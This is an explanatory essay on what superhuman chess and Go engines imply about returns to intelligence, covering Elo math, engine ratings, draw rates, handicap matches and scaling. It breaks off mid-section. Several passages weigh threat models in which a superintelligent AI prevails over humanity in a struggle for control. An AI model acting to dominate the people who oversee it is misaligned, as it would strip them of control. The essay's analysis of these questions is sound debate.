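# What superhuman skill in games says about the returns to intelligence in open domains

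## The question and how skill is measured

Chess and Go are among the activities at which machines have outperformed people the longest. The programs that play these games are called engines. Well-known ones include Stockfish and Leela for chess and KataGo for Go. The chess engine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and within about ten years the best human players could no longer expect to win. There have therefore been about two decades of contests in which one side is far more skilled than any person.

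People who write about superintelligence draw on experience with game engines because they have nothing closer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task, and nobody has such a system to study. A game engine is superhuman at only one thing, but anyone can download it and play against it. For this reason, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats chess programs as a preview, and it draws the fairly modest lesson that superintelligence is not omnipotence.

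In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a person playing chess against Stockfish cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. The person can still easily predict who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AI acting in the world becomes more capable, its individual actions will become harder to predict, but it will be easier to predict that it gets what it was steering towards.

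In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman point out that a ten-dollar calculator does arithmetic better than any human, yet nobody fears that calculators will take over. They grant that game engines are more worrying in some ways. Engines need no human partner. Even their creators do not fully understand the engines that learn by themselves, and these engines will accept a short-term loss, such as losing a queen, to win much later. Whether a chess engine is more like a superintelligence or a calculator depends partly on what kind of task chess is.

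### Closed games, open domains and headroom

A closed game has fixed rules, a fixed set of moves and a clear result, as in chess, where every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. An open domain is a field of real activity, such as running a company, where nobody has fixed the options, the rivals or the measure of success in advance. A chief executive can change the product, buy a competitor or lobby for a new law. A rival can arrive from another industry, and shareholders may still disagree years later about whether the chief executive did well.

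The skill ceiling is the best result any player could reach in a task. In checkers the ceiling is a draw against an opponent who also makes no mistakes, and computers have played at that level since 2007. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. Noughts and crosses has no headroom above a trained adult, who never loses, so even a superintelligence could only draw against one. In fast arithmetic, by contrast, a computer has room to do billions of times better than a person, according to *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment.

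It is hard to judge how much headroom there is above your own level of skill. Arbital quotes a reaction to AlphaGo, the program that overtook the best Go players: "We thought we were one or two stones below God", followed by a revised estimate of three or four. (A stronger Go player gives a weaker one extra stones as a head start.) *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a comic short story by Yudkowsky, is about the same mistake. A small-town club player believes he knows every key idea in chess and is therefore in the same top tier as the professionals. He gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, loses, and blames luck. The story then turns to people who think human intelligence is already near the top of what is possible. It seems fair as a warning about self-assessment, but it cannot show that any other field has much headroom, because Yudkowsky chose a game already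 known to have a lot.

### Three steps from computing power to power over rivals

An argument that starts from chess engines and ends with a machine that prevails over humanity has to take three steps:

1. Computing power or effort produces skill.
2. Skill produces better results in a task.
3. Better results produce power over rivals.

Chess looks like the best case for the claim that computing power produces skill. Genewein and colleagues use chess engines to illustrate the argument that if more computing means more intelligence, scaling alone might carry AI from human level to superintelligence. They add the qualification that brute-force search fails even in chess, because there are too many possible continuations for any computer to examine. Engines became strong by using rules of thumb and trained estimates of which side stands better to reduce the number of lines they search. Extra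 hardware helps an engine much more if it already searches well.

How far skill improves results depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, more skill stops helping almost at once. In an election forecast, part of the outcome is random or unknowable, so any predictor using the available information will have some error left, usually called irreducible error. Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would also apply to a superintelligence: measurements have finite precision, building things takes time and energy, and an experiment on a living organism or an economy can go only as fast as its subject unless someone can simulate it well enough.

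Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor single out the step from results to power in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely but deny that power must follow. Barak and Edelman's calculator is the plainest illustration, since it outperforms everyone at its task but has no power over anyone. The extreme form of power is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to prevail over all its rivals combined.

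In an open domain, the steps from computing power to skill, from skill to results, and from results to dominance over rivals each need separate evidence. A chart of engine strength against processor speed supports the claim that computing power produces skill in chess, but it doesn't show what a more skilled forecaster would gain. If a program diagnoses patients better than doctors do in a trial, that shows skill producing results, but not whether the program's owner can dominate anyone. The distinction is easy to miss in chess because a player's skill is a number calculated from results, and those results are victories over rivals, so establishing the skill establishes the other two by definition.

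### The Elo rating

The number in question is the Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the system, and his book *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) sets it out. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where the score is the player's share of the available points. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. With 400 points the power is 10^(−1), and 1/1.1 gives 0.91. With 800 points it is 10^(−2), and 1/1.01 gives 0.99. The pattern is clearer in the ratio between the two players' points, which grows tenfold with every 400 points of lead, as ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* explains.

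| Rating lead | Ratio of points | Expected score of the stronger player | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 200 | 3.2 : 1 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 10 : 1 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 100 : 1 | 99% | 1 |

The first 200 points of rating lead add 26 percentage points to the score, but going from a lead of 400 to 800 adds only eight, because the score is already close to its maximum of 100%.

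The formula rests on a simple model of a game, in which each player's performance varies around a typical level and the better performance wins. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* shows that the formula follows if this variation has a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell shape, with the same spread for both players. A rating gap therefore expresses a difference in skill relative to how much luck and form affect a single game. If the game involved more luck, the same difference in knowledge would produce a smaller gap.

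Elo worked with the normal curve instead, and the official tables still differ slightly from the formula. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, list an expected score of 76% for a 200-point lead, 92% for 400 and 100% for anything above 735. The difference is trivial at 200 points, but at 800 a normal curve that fits FIDE's table gives the weaker player about a quarter of a point in 100 games, while the formula gives a full point. FIDE also counts any gap above 400 points as 400 when it updates the ratings of players below 2650. The top engines are rated more than 800 points above the best human rating ever reached, and the exact percentages are not very reliable at that distance.

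A player's expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing, since a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. This is different from the probability of winning, and course notes from the University at Buffalo use the term "points expectation" to avoid confusing the two. For example, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76 out of 100, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. The post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* applies the distinction to a hypothetical 100-game match between Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen at his peak, in which Carlsen's expected one point would almost certainly come from two draws.

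After each event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the rule as new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses a K of 20 for most established players below 2400. With that K, a player rated 2000 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2200, and gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, for a win.

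A performance rating is the rating that would predict a player's actual score against given opponents. The common method takes the opponents' average rating and adds a figure from FIDE's conversion table. Someone who scores 7.5 out of 10 against opponents averaging 2400 has a performance rating of 2400 + 193 = 2593. The method fails for a perfect score, which no finite rating predicts. FIDE's table lists a "notional" 800 for that case and describes the true figure as indeterminate. If an engine wins every game against people, those games therefore show only that it is very strong and can't give it a measurable performance rating.

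An Elo rating describes chess skill with one number. This requires a regularity in the results: if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will usually beat the third. Chess results mostly follow this pattern. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a club player objects at length that chess skill is too varied for one number, and is told that the ratings need only this regularity, not a single quantity inside the player's head. The scale has no top. FIDE calls it arbitrary, and adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating alone does not show how far a player is from perfect play.

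### Arbital's scale of ability

Arbital's scale places a program relative to people and to the ceiling. It has a few finer gradations, but these are the main levels:

| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Weaker than people, though capable of surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess on a home computer in 1991 against a strong amateur |
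| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers programs in 2007 |

The date for efficient chess is tentative, and Arbital marks it as needing a citation. It depends on how teams of a human and an engine fared in "advanced chess". *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, describes how these teams originally divided the work: the engine calculated and checked tactics, while the human supplied strategic judgement and candidate moves. Kasparov thought that skilful handling of several engines could make up for weaker chess. Stronger engines changed the basis of the partnership. The survey also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of human–AI experiments in many fields. On average, teams did better than unaided humans but no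 better than the stronger partner alone.

A program need not reach these levels in order. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is optimal but not superhuman, because people can play it perfectly too. Stockfish is superhuman at chess without being fully efficient. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example of a fortress, a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. People can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search comes within reach of the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A person could correct the engine here, though a reply to the post notes that such positions are rare and that the developers have not found the extra playing strength from a fix worth the added complexity. Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence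 could not play provably optimal chess, because the proof would require searching the whole game tree.

### Two readings of the game evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a large enough gap in skill decides any contest. In their view, people happened to meet such a gap first in games, and a system that steers events in the world much better than people do will reach its goals as dependably as Stockfish wins. They think odd blind spots like the fortress would not save the weaker side.

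Narayanan and Kapoor think games are misleading because human limits hold back performance there more than in most real tasks. People lose to machines at chess because they are slower, they argue, but speed matters in few real tasks. In many of those tasks some error is unavoidable, so trained humans already perform close to the best possible level. Barak and Edelman likewise expect diminishing returns to strategic skill in an unpredictable world, where people can use AI tools of their own, unlike chess players facing an engine.

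## How far engines stand above people and below perfect play

Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804 points. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached. The best engines are rated roughly 3800 to 4100.

Engine ratings come from enthusiasts who make programs play each other. By May 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL, 2026) had collected nearly two million fast games between 2,782 programs. Stefan Pohl runs slower games on two notebook computers, giving each engine half an hour per game plus five seconds a move (Pohl, 2026). CCRL also keeps lists for chess variants that shuffle the pieces on the back rank, such as Fischer Random chess, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* gives recent figures for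 those (Banks, 2026).

| List | Stockfish version | Rating | Lead over Carlsen's 2804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, blitz, May 2026 | 17.1 | 3792 | 988 |
| Banks, Chess324 variant, September 2026 | 18 | 3829 | 1025 |
| Pohl, November 2026 | 19 | 3905 | 1101 |
| Banks, Fischer Random, September 2026 | 18 | 4093 | 1289 |

The last column subtracts a number on one scale from a number on another, so it is only a rough guide.

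### Two separate pools

A rating predicts results only among players linked by games, directly or through shared opponents. The chess site Lichess warns its users that ratings from different servers can't be compared, because each describes skill within one pool of players. People and engines are in separate pools, since no human plays in the engine lists, and someone has to choose a reference number for calculating the engines' ratings. Pohl sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the rest from that. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines have had no realistic human-style rating since they became superhuman.

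Stockfish 17.1's rating depends a good deal on which list is used. It has 3792 points on CCRL's blitz list and 3857 on Pohl's, and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) gives it 4081 on the Fischer Random list. The three lists differ in hardware, time limits, starting positions, opponents and the fixed point of the rating scale, and none of the three ratings is directly comparable with Carlsen's.

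A match between Carlsen and Stockfish would not settle how large the engine's lead is. The Elo formula gives him one point in about 300 games if the lead is 988 points, and one in about 1,700 if it is 1289, so a hundred straight losses would fit either figure. The human and engine rating pools therefore have to be joined through weaker programs. People once played early engines often enough to rate them, those engines played better ones, and so on up to Stockfish. Each link adds some error. A lead of about a thousand points is a fair summary, but the true figure could be a few hundred points higher or lower.

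Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that we can measure how far engines surpass people only because chess is competitive. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked programs well by grading their moves. By the late 1990s that method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won. A grandmaster who plays an engine can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than people, but games between engines can show the difference. In a field such as medicine, an AI system might prescribe an unusual treatment for good reasons, and experts grading its answers could mark that treatment as a mistake.

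### The gap compared with the human range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives human chess ratings from around 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. The best engines are above the champion by between half and two thirds of that 2000-point range. Programs took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800, which is 37 points a year. If the thousand or so points gained since Deep Blue's match in 1997 are on anything like the same scale, the pace since then has been about 35 a year. On this measure, programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best humans.

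AI Impacts uses the chess figures to argue against Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of possible minds. If that were true of chess, programs would have crossed the human range very quickly, but they took decades. Chess seems to be a clear counterexample, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, and AI Impacts notes that its best-documented cases are board games, which may be unusual. The bottom of the chess scale is also rather arbitrary. Someone who has just learned the rules plays far better than a program that picks legal moves at random, so the human range would look like a smaller part of a scale that started with random moves.

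Half the rating range does not correspond to half the knowledge. A gap of 1000 rating points means the same ratio of expected scores, about 316 to 1, anywhere on the scale, but what a player has to learn to gain those points may be quite different at 1000 and at 3000.

### Why chess has a ceiling

Perfect play never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) reported a proof that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, while chess has somewhere near 10^44 or 10^45, so a proof by the same means is out of reach for chess. In September 2026, Elon Musk was still predicting a full solution (Dornbusch, 2026, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*).

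Most experts nevertheless believe that chess is a draw, and a good reason to think so is that stronger engines draw more often on the engine lists. The figures below are approximate and come from the engines near each rating on CCRL's blitz list, where games start from ordinary openings.

| Engines rated near | Share of their games drawn |
|---|---|
| 2500 | about a quarter |
| 3000 | about a third |
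| 3500 | about three fifths |
| 3750 and above | about four fifths |

If White had a forced win from the starting position that engines could gradually learn to find, White should win more often as engines improve. Instead, draws have increased. This suggests that White has no forced win, but doesn't prove it, since a forced win could be so long that no engine has come close to finding it.

A drawn game gives testers little evidence about which program is better, so Pohl has compiled collections of openings that leave White with a large advantage. The Stockfish developers adopted one for their own tests, and Pohl expected this to reduce their draw rate from around 90% to around 50% (*New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*). *UHO 2022 Openings released* recommends a set of positions in which an engine puts White a little over one pawn ahead. To keep the contest fair, engines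 play each opening twice, swapping colours between games.

Top engines now rarely make a serious mistake. In the 39,000 games of Pohl's list for November 2026, White won 14,243 and Black, starting from the worse position, won 41, or about one game in 950. In practice, the only open question in these games is whether White's advantage is enough to win. These games may also be getting less useful for comparing the top engines. Kappe noticed in *UHO Draw Death?* in 2022 that pairs of games between the top ten or so engines were starting to end 1–1, with each engine winning from the better side. A tester learns as little from such a pair as from two draws.

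Draws put a limit on ratings. Suppose that chess is a draw and a perfect player, who by definition never loses, plays many games against an engine. The engine holds the draw in some share of the games and loses the rest. The perfect player's lead then follows from the Elo formula:

| Games the engine draws | Perfect player's score | Perfect player's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
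| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

An engine that drew half its games against a perfect opponent would have less than 200 points left to gain by this measure. Further improvements would earn it fewer and fewer points, because it would have fewer losses left to turn into draws. Nobody knows which row describes Stockfish. The engines closest to it in strength draw about four fifths of their games, but a perfect opponent would presumably punish some errors that those engines miss.

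Perfect play in this sense needn't be the most effective play. In a drawn position, many moves may keep the draw, and a perfect player could always choose the one that gives its opponent the fewest chances to go wrong. It would still often beat club players, who blunder even when they aren't under pressure. Against a strong grandmaster, it might score less than Stockfish, which tends to pick moves that keep up the pressure. The rating of perfect play therefore depends, even within one pool of players, on how the perfect player chooses between equally correct moves.

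### A limit of 4000?

Frederic Friedel, who co-founded ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that a player who calculates deeply enough can steer any game to at least a draw. He estimates that this happens at an Elo rating of around 4000, beyond which even a much faster computer could not win games against an opponent of similar strength. Much of the article consists of ChatGPT's replies to his questions, and one reply links the figure to a conversation in the early 1980s between Friedel and Ken Thompson, who had built the first endgame databases. In ChatGPT's account, Friedel asked whether a computer that knew the result of every position would play its first move and announce mate. Thompson thought not, because even a computer with that knowledge can't force a win where none exists.

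A chatbot's retelling is a poor record of what Thompson said, but Friedel's own reasoning is sound if chess is a draw. The number given for the ceiling is much less certain, since Friedel offers no calculation for it. One of his readers recalls getting about 3800 around 2010 by extending the rising draw rate to the point where every game is drawn, and now thinks 3700 may be closer. Pohl's list has Stockfish 19 above both figures, and the Fischer Random list has several engines above 4000. The lists fix their ratings to different reference points, so these ratings don't show that engines have passed the ceiling. A ceiling is meaningful only as a distance from a particular player in a particular pool.

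Another reader notes that the argument applies to the usual starting position. White might be able to force a win from some of the 960 starting positions in Fischer Random chess. Ratings would still be limited if opponents played each position twice, switching colors, because two perfect players would each win with White and tie overall.

Go players measure the gap in handicap stones, the head start a weaker player needs against a stronger one. Arbital quotes a revised estimate that professionals are three or four stones below God, meaning a perfect player. This unit refers to something on the board rather than to a pool of opponents, but the estimate is still a guess because no one has a perfect player to test it against. AlphaGo could show only that the earlier estimate of one or two stones was too low. The best players of a game thousands of years old were wrong by about two stones, which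 is a reason to distrust similar estimates in fields where no stronger player has yet appeared.

### Positions that engines misjudge

Fortresses, which a person can recognise at a glance, are the usual example of positions that top engines get wrong. Neural-network engines don't solve the problem, since Leela does no better in such positions than Stockfish, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. The same post describes a puzzle that its author and a friend analysed for hours and concluded was a draw. The engine initially gave a different evaluation, but this moved towards a draw as they stepped through the engine's own moves. In a reply to a comment, the author also cites composed studies with solutions a couple of hundred moves long. People can follow these because every move is forced, while the engine has too many side branches to search.

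How developers improve Stockfish helps explain why such gaps persist. They accept a change only if it performs well in a long series of games between versions of the program, where a fix for rare positions gains little. The process therefore selects for winning games rather than for understanding all positions correctly.

The post concludes that an AI could likewise have gaps that any beginner can see and still defeat humanity in a struggle for control. In chess, such gaps plainly don't stop an engine from beating people. Nobody beats Stockfish by knowing about fortresses, because Stockfish has usually won long before one can arise. Whether a gap matters depends on how often it comes up and whether an opponent can bring it about. In Go, researchers have found strategies that bring about such situations against very strong programs. How often an opponent could do this outside games is an open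 question, and the fortress example can't settle it.

### What extra computing buys

Before the current generation of engines, two studies measured how playing strength grew with computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves, as AlphaZero had done for chess and Go. Jones varied the size of the board from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the size of the neural network, and the length of training. Strength followed the same curve on every board. Below some minimum amount of computing, the programs played no better than at random. Above it, their ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing until they reached perfect play.

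A gain of 500 points for a tenfold increase in computing is about 150 points for a doubling. Jones's rule of thumb is that a program needs about twice its opponent's computing to win two thirds of the games. The slope changed little on larger boards, but each extra row and column raised the computing needed for perfect play about sevenfold. On small Hex boards, then, skill climbs steadily with computing until it reaches a ceiling, as people infer it does in chess. Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during the game.

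In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied past progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power accounts for 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and that linear gains in all five required exponential growth in computing. Three of the five are not games, so the pattern of repeated doublings for equal steps isn't limited to contests with a fixed board, though what counts as an equal step differs by field.

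The evidence for modern chess engines is more scattered. When the Stockfish team released Stockfish 11 in January 2020, it estimated that the engine, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could play level with the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. If each doubling were worth 70 rating points, a typical figure for chess engines, Stockfish would lead by about 700 points with equal time. This figure is based on the team's estimate rather than a match result.

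Better software can substitute for hardware. According to the Stockfish announcement, someone who moved from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster at about the same quality. That is equivalent to two and a half doublings of computing speed, gained in about three years without buying anything. Any historical chart of ratings against dates mixes these two sources of progress, so attributing the whole rise to hardware overstates the effect of each doubling.

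Improvements seem to be getting smaller near the top. The Stockfish team announced gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 17 over version 16, up to 46 for 18 over 17, and up to 44 for 19 over 18. These add up to at most 136 points, but in Pohl's slower games Stockfish 19 is only 94 points above Stockfish 16. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the announcements give upper figures and testing conditions differ. But a shortfall would also be expected if engines draw more often when they have more time to think, since that leaves a better version less room to outscore an older one.

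CCRL's blitz list has a similar hint. An engine called Reckless, apparently running on a single processor, was only 26 points behind Stockfish 17.1 running on eight, and it drew nine games out of ten. The programs differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra processors. But if seven more processors were worth 200 points at this level, Reckless would have to be a far better program than Stockfish to finish so close, and the two are about equal on the variant lists.

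### Felten's argument from chess to self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used chess to question this in a January 2018 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He showed that computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, since the 1980s, even though computing capacity and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

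Felten then asks what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. The rate at which a machine improves its successors would depend on its skill as a designer, and that skill would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If I is intelligence and T is time,

dI/dT = k log I

where k is a constant. The solution grows roughly like T log T. This is barely faster than a straight line: going from T = 1000 to T = 2000 makes T log T about 2.2 times as large, where a straight line would give exactly 2. On these assumptions there is feedback, because smarter machines do improve faster, but there is no explosion. Felten says nobody can know whether machine design is really like this. He finds it very plausible, and he puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

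The weak point is the choice of unit. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it is for predicting games, but the difference between two players' Elo ratings is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, meaning the expected ratio of their points. A straight line on an Elo chart could therefore just as well be read as exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent.

Suppose each doubling of computing adds 70 Elo points to an engine's rating. Each doubling then multiplies the engine's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5. The table shows an engine that starts level with that opponent and receives increasing amounts of computing.

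| Computing | Rating lead | Odds | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 2× | 70 | 1.5 : 1 | 60% |
| 4× | 140 | 2.2 : 1 | 69% |
| 16× | 280 | 5 : 1 | 83% |
| 256× | 560 | 25 : 1 | 96% |
| 65,536× | 1120 | 631 : 1 | 99.8% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the returns to computing look different in each. The share of points shows sharply diminishing returns, with the last eight doublings adding less than four percentage points. The rating rises by the same amount with each doubling. The odds rise by more with each doubling than with the one before, although they still grow more slowly than the computing does.

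Felten's equation gives a different answer if skill at machine design behaves like the odds instead of the rating. With 70 points per doubling, the odds grow as computing to the power 0.58. If intelligence stands in for computing, as it does in Felten's analogy, the equation becomes

dI/dT = k I^0.58

and intelligence grows roughly like T^2.4. Doubling the time then multiplies intelligence by more than five. That is much faster than T log T, though it is still slower than exponential growth. The borderline is 120 points per doubling, where the odds double whenever computing does and growth becomes exponential. Jones's figure for Hex, 150 points per doubling, lies beyond the borderline. On paper it would give a curve that goes to infinity in a finite time, which Felten rightly rules out for any real machine.

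Neither the rating nor the odds measures how much design work a better designer gets done, which is what the argument depends on. Whether machine design resembles Hex or chess is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether self-improvement explodes. Felten's post does rebut Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it describes a consistent world in which machines improve themselves and nothing explodes. But it gives little reason to think that we live in that world. Showing that would require measuring research output directly, in a unit that people care about for its own sake.

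Felten also makes an argument about how results in the world respond to computing power, and Elo ratings neither support nor undermine it. He writes that computing power has improved about ten-billionfold over several decades, but people are not ten billion times happier or healthier. Each doubling helps to find some new drugs or evaluate some treatments better, but the gain in health is modest.

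### Where one number fails

All of these calculations assume that a single number can represent a player's strength. The simplest case where this fails is a cycle. Suppose player A scores 80% against B, B scores 80% against C, and C scores 80% against A. Each player averages 50%, so the Elo system gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing. Each prediction is off by 30 percentage points, and playing more games would not reduce the error.

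*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, compares a game to an upright spinning top. Height is general strength, and width is the number of such cycles among players of about that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where there are many different ways to be fairly good, and narrows towards the tip, where the remaining players approach perfect play. The paper proves that a broad class of games has this shape and finds it in nine real games. The shape implies that a large enough lead in general strength usually overrides differences in style. Some cycles do include a very strong program, as the special strategies in Go show, but ordinary training seldom finds them.

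Elo ratings can also fail when there are no cycles. Elo assumes that rating gaps add up, so if A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C and score 91% against C. If A scored only 80%, the order of the three players would still be clear, but Elo's predictions would be wrong. Quentin Bertrand, Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel showed in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (2023) that Elo can misjudge strength even in simple games without cycles. They propose giving each player two numbers, one for skill and one for consistency, and tested the idea on results from games between people and between programs.

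This matters most for Stockfish's thousand-point lead over Carlsen, which is a sum of many smaller gaps measured between engines close enough in strength to take points off each other. If those gaps don't add up exactly, Carlsen could score somewhat more or less than one point in 300 games. Stockfish is certainly stronger, since engines hundreds of points below it already beat the best human players.

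## Handicap matches: how much material skill can replace

A handicap makes the outcome of a contest between a person and an engine uncertain again. If the engine starts without a knight, a rook or a queen, strong players can win or draw some games, and testers can look for the break-even rating, at which a human scores half the points. Handicap matches also provide evidence about how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources, which rating lists can't do.

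### A club player against Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) describes a series of games that the blogger titotal played against Stockfish 14, with pieces missing from the engine's side. Titotal plays online for fun and has an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100. Stockfish is rated 3549, so under the Elo formula a player at titotal's level would be expected to score one point in about 1.3 million games at even material.

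| Missing from Stockfish's side | Results for titotal |
|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more (roughly 2% wins) |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses |
| Queen | One loss in ten games (roughly 90% wins) |

The standard piece values are 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet an extra rook helped Stockfish's opponent far less. According to titotal, this is because the extra rook stays shut in the corner until late in the game. Until then Stockfish is in effect playing against equal forces, and it had usually won back most of the material before the rook could join in.

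An extra queen was much easier to use. The plan was to avoid complications and exchange pieces at every chance. The human side starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

The experiment responded to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. His comparison implies that the details of the fight don't matter, because the amateur will lose anyway. But an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish, and titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. titotal accepts that deciding what would count as a queen outside chess is a separate problem.

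One person played all of these games, and the figure for two bishops comes from only four of them. The results also seem odd given what chess players know about handicaps.

### Why a knight is worth more to a master than to a child

titotal quotes a rule from Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who worked on the Komodo engine and now runs Leela's handicap bots, that a handicap is worth more rating points when the players are stronger. Kaufman bases the rule on long experience giving odds to students, and illustrates it with pairs of players for whom an extra knight makes a fair match.

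| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Value of the knight in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 (Kaufman himself) | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman puts the value of a knight handicap at about 1000 rating points when the player receiving the knight is around International Master level, but only about 50 between average eight-year-olds.

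Beginners lose pieces by accident several times a game, so starting with an extra knight is a small advantage that may be gone in five moves. Masters rarely give a piece away, so their extra knight is usually still there in the endgame, where it decides the result. Elo measures skill relative to the variation in play, so the same knight is worth more Elo points between stronger players, who make smaller errors.

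By this rule, two bishops should be worth several hundred rating points to a player rated 1100. In titotal's four games at those odds, they were worth about 2450 points, the entire rating gap between titotal and Stockfish. Four games are a small sample, but the ten games at queen odds were even more lopsided. Either titotal was much stronger than 1100, or Stockfish played far below its rating when it started behind.

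Experiments with engines alone showed roughly the opposite of Kaufman's rule. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze had Stockfish 11 play against itself at 20 search depths, from one move ahead to 20. Each version played with a full set of pieces and with 20 different combinations of pieces missing, making 420 competitors, and every pair met 18 times. The versions that searched least lost more rating points per missing piece than those that searched deepest.

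The two findings could both be right for the players they cover. Hintze's weakest version has an estimated rating of about 1600 with a full set of pieces, and even its shallow search can detect that a piece is under attack, so it doesn't blunder the way a child does. Versions that search deeply also draw more games, and a side that can hold a draw with a piece missing loses less from the handicap. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because the raw figures ran from about −2500 to 5000 and Hintze had to fit several curves to turn them into realistic ratings. He therefore treats the results as a well-informed hypothesis. Kaufman's rule has an advantage for matches between people and engines because it is based on games that people played.

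### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, which works well in an even game but badly in a lost one. Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two candidate moves. A quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning. The other move sets a trap, and the engine's chance is 80% if the human misses the trap but 1% if the human sees it. An engine that expects perfect replies compares 5% with 1% and plays the quiet move. But if people miss this trap in four games out of ten, setting it gives the engine a 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 80%, or about 33%, chance of winning.

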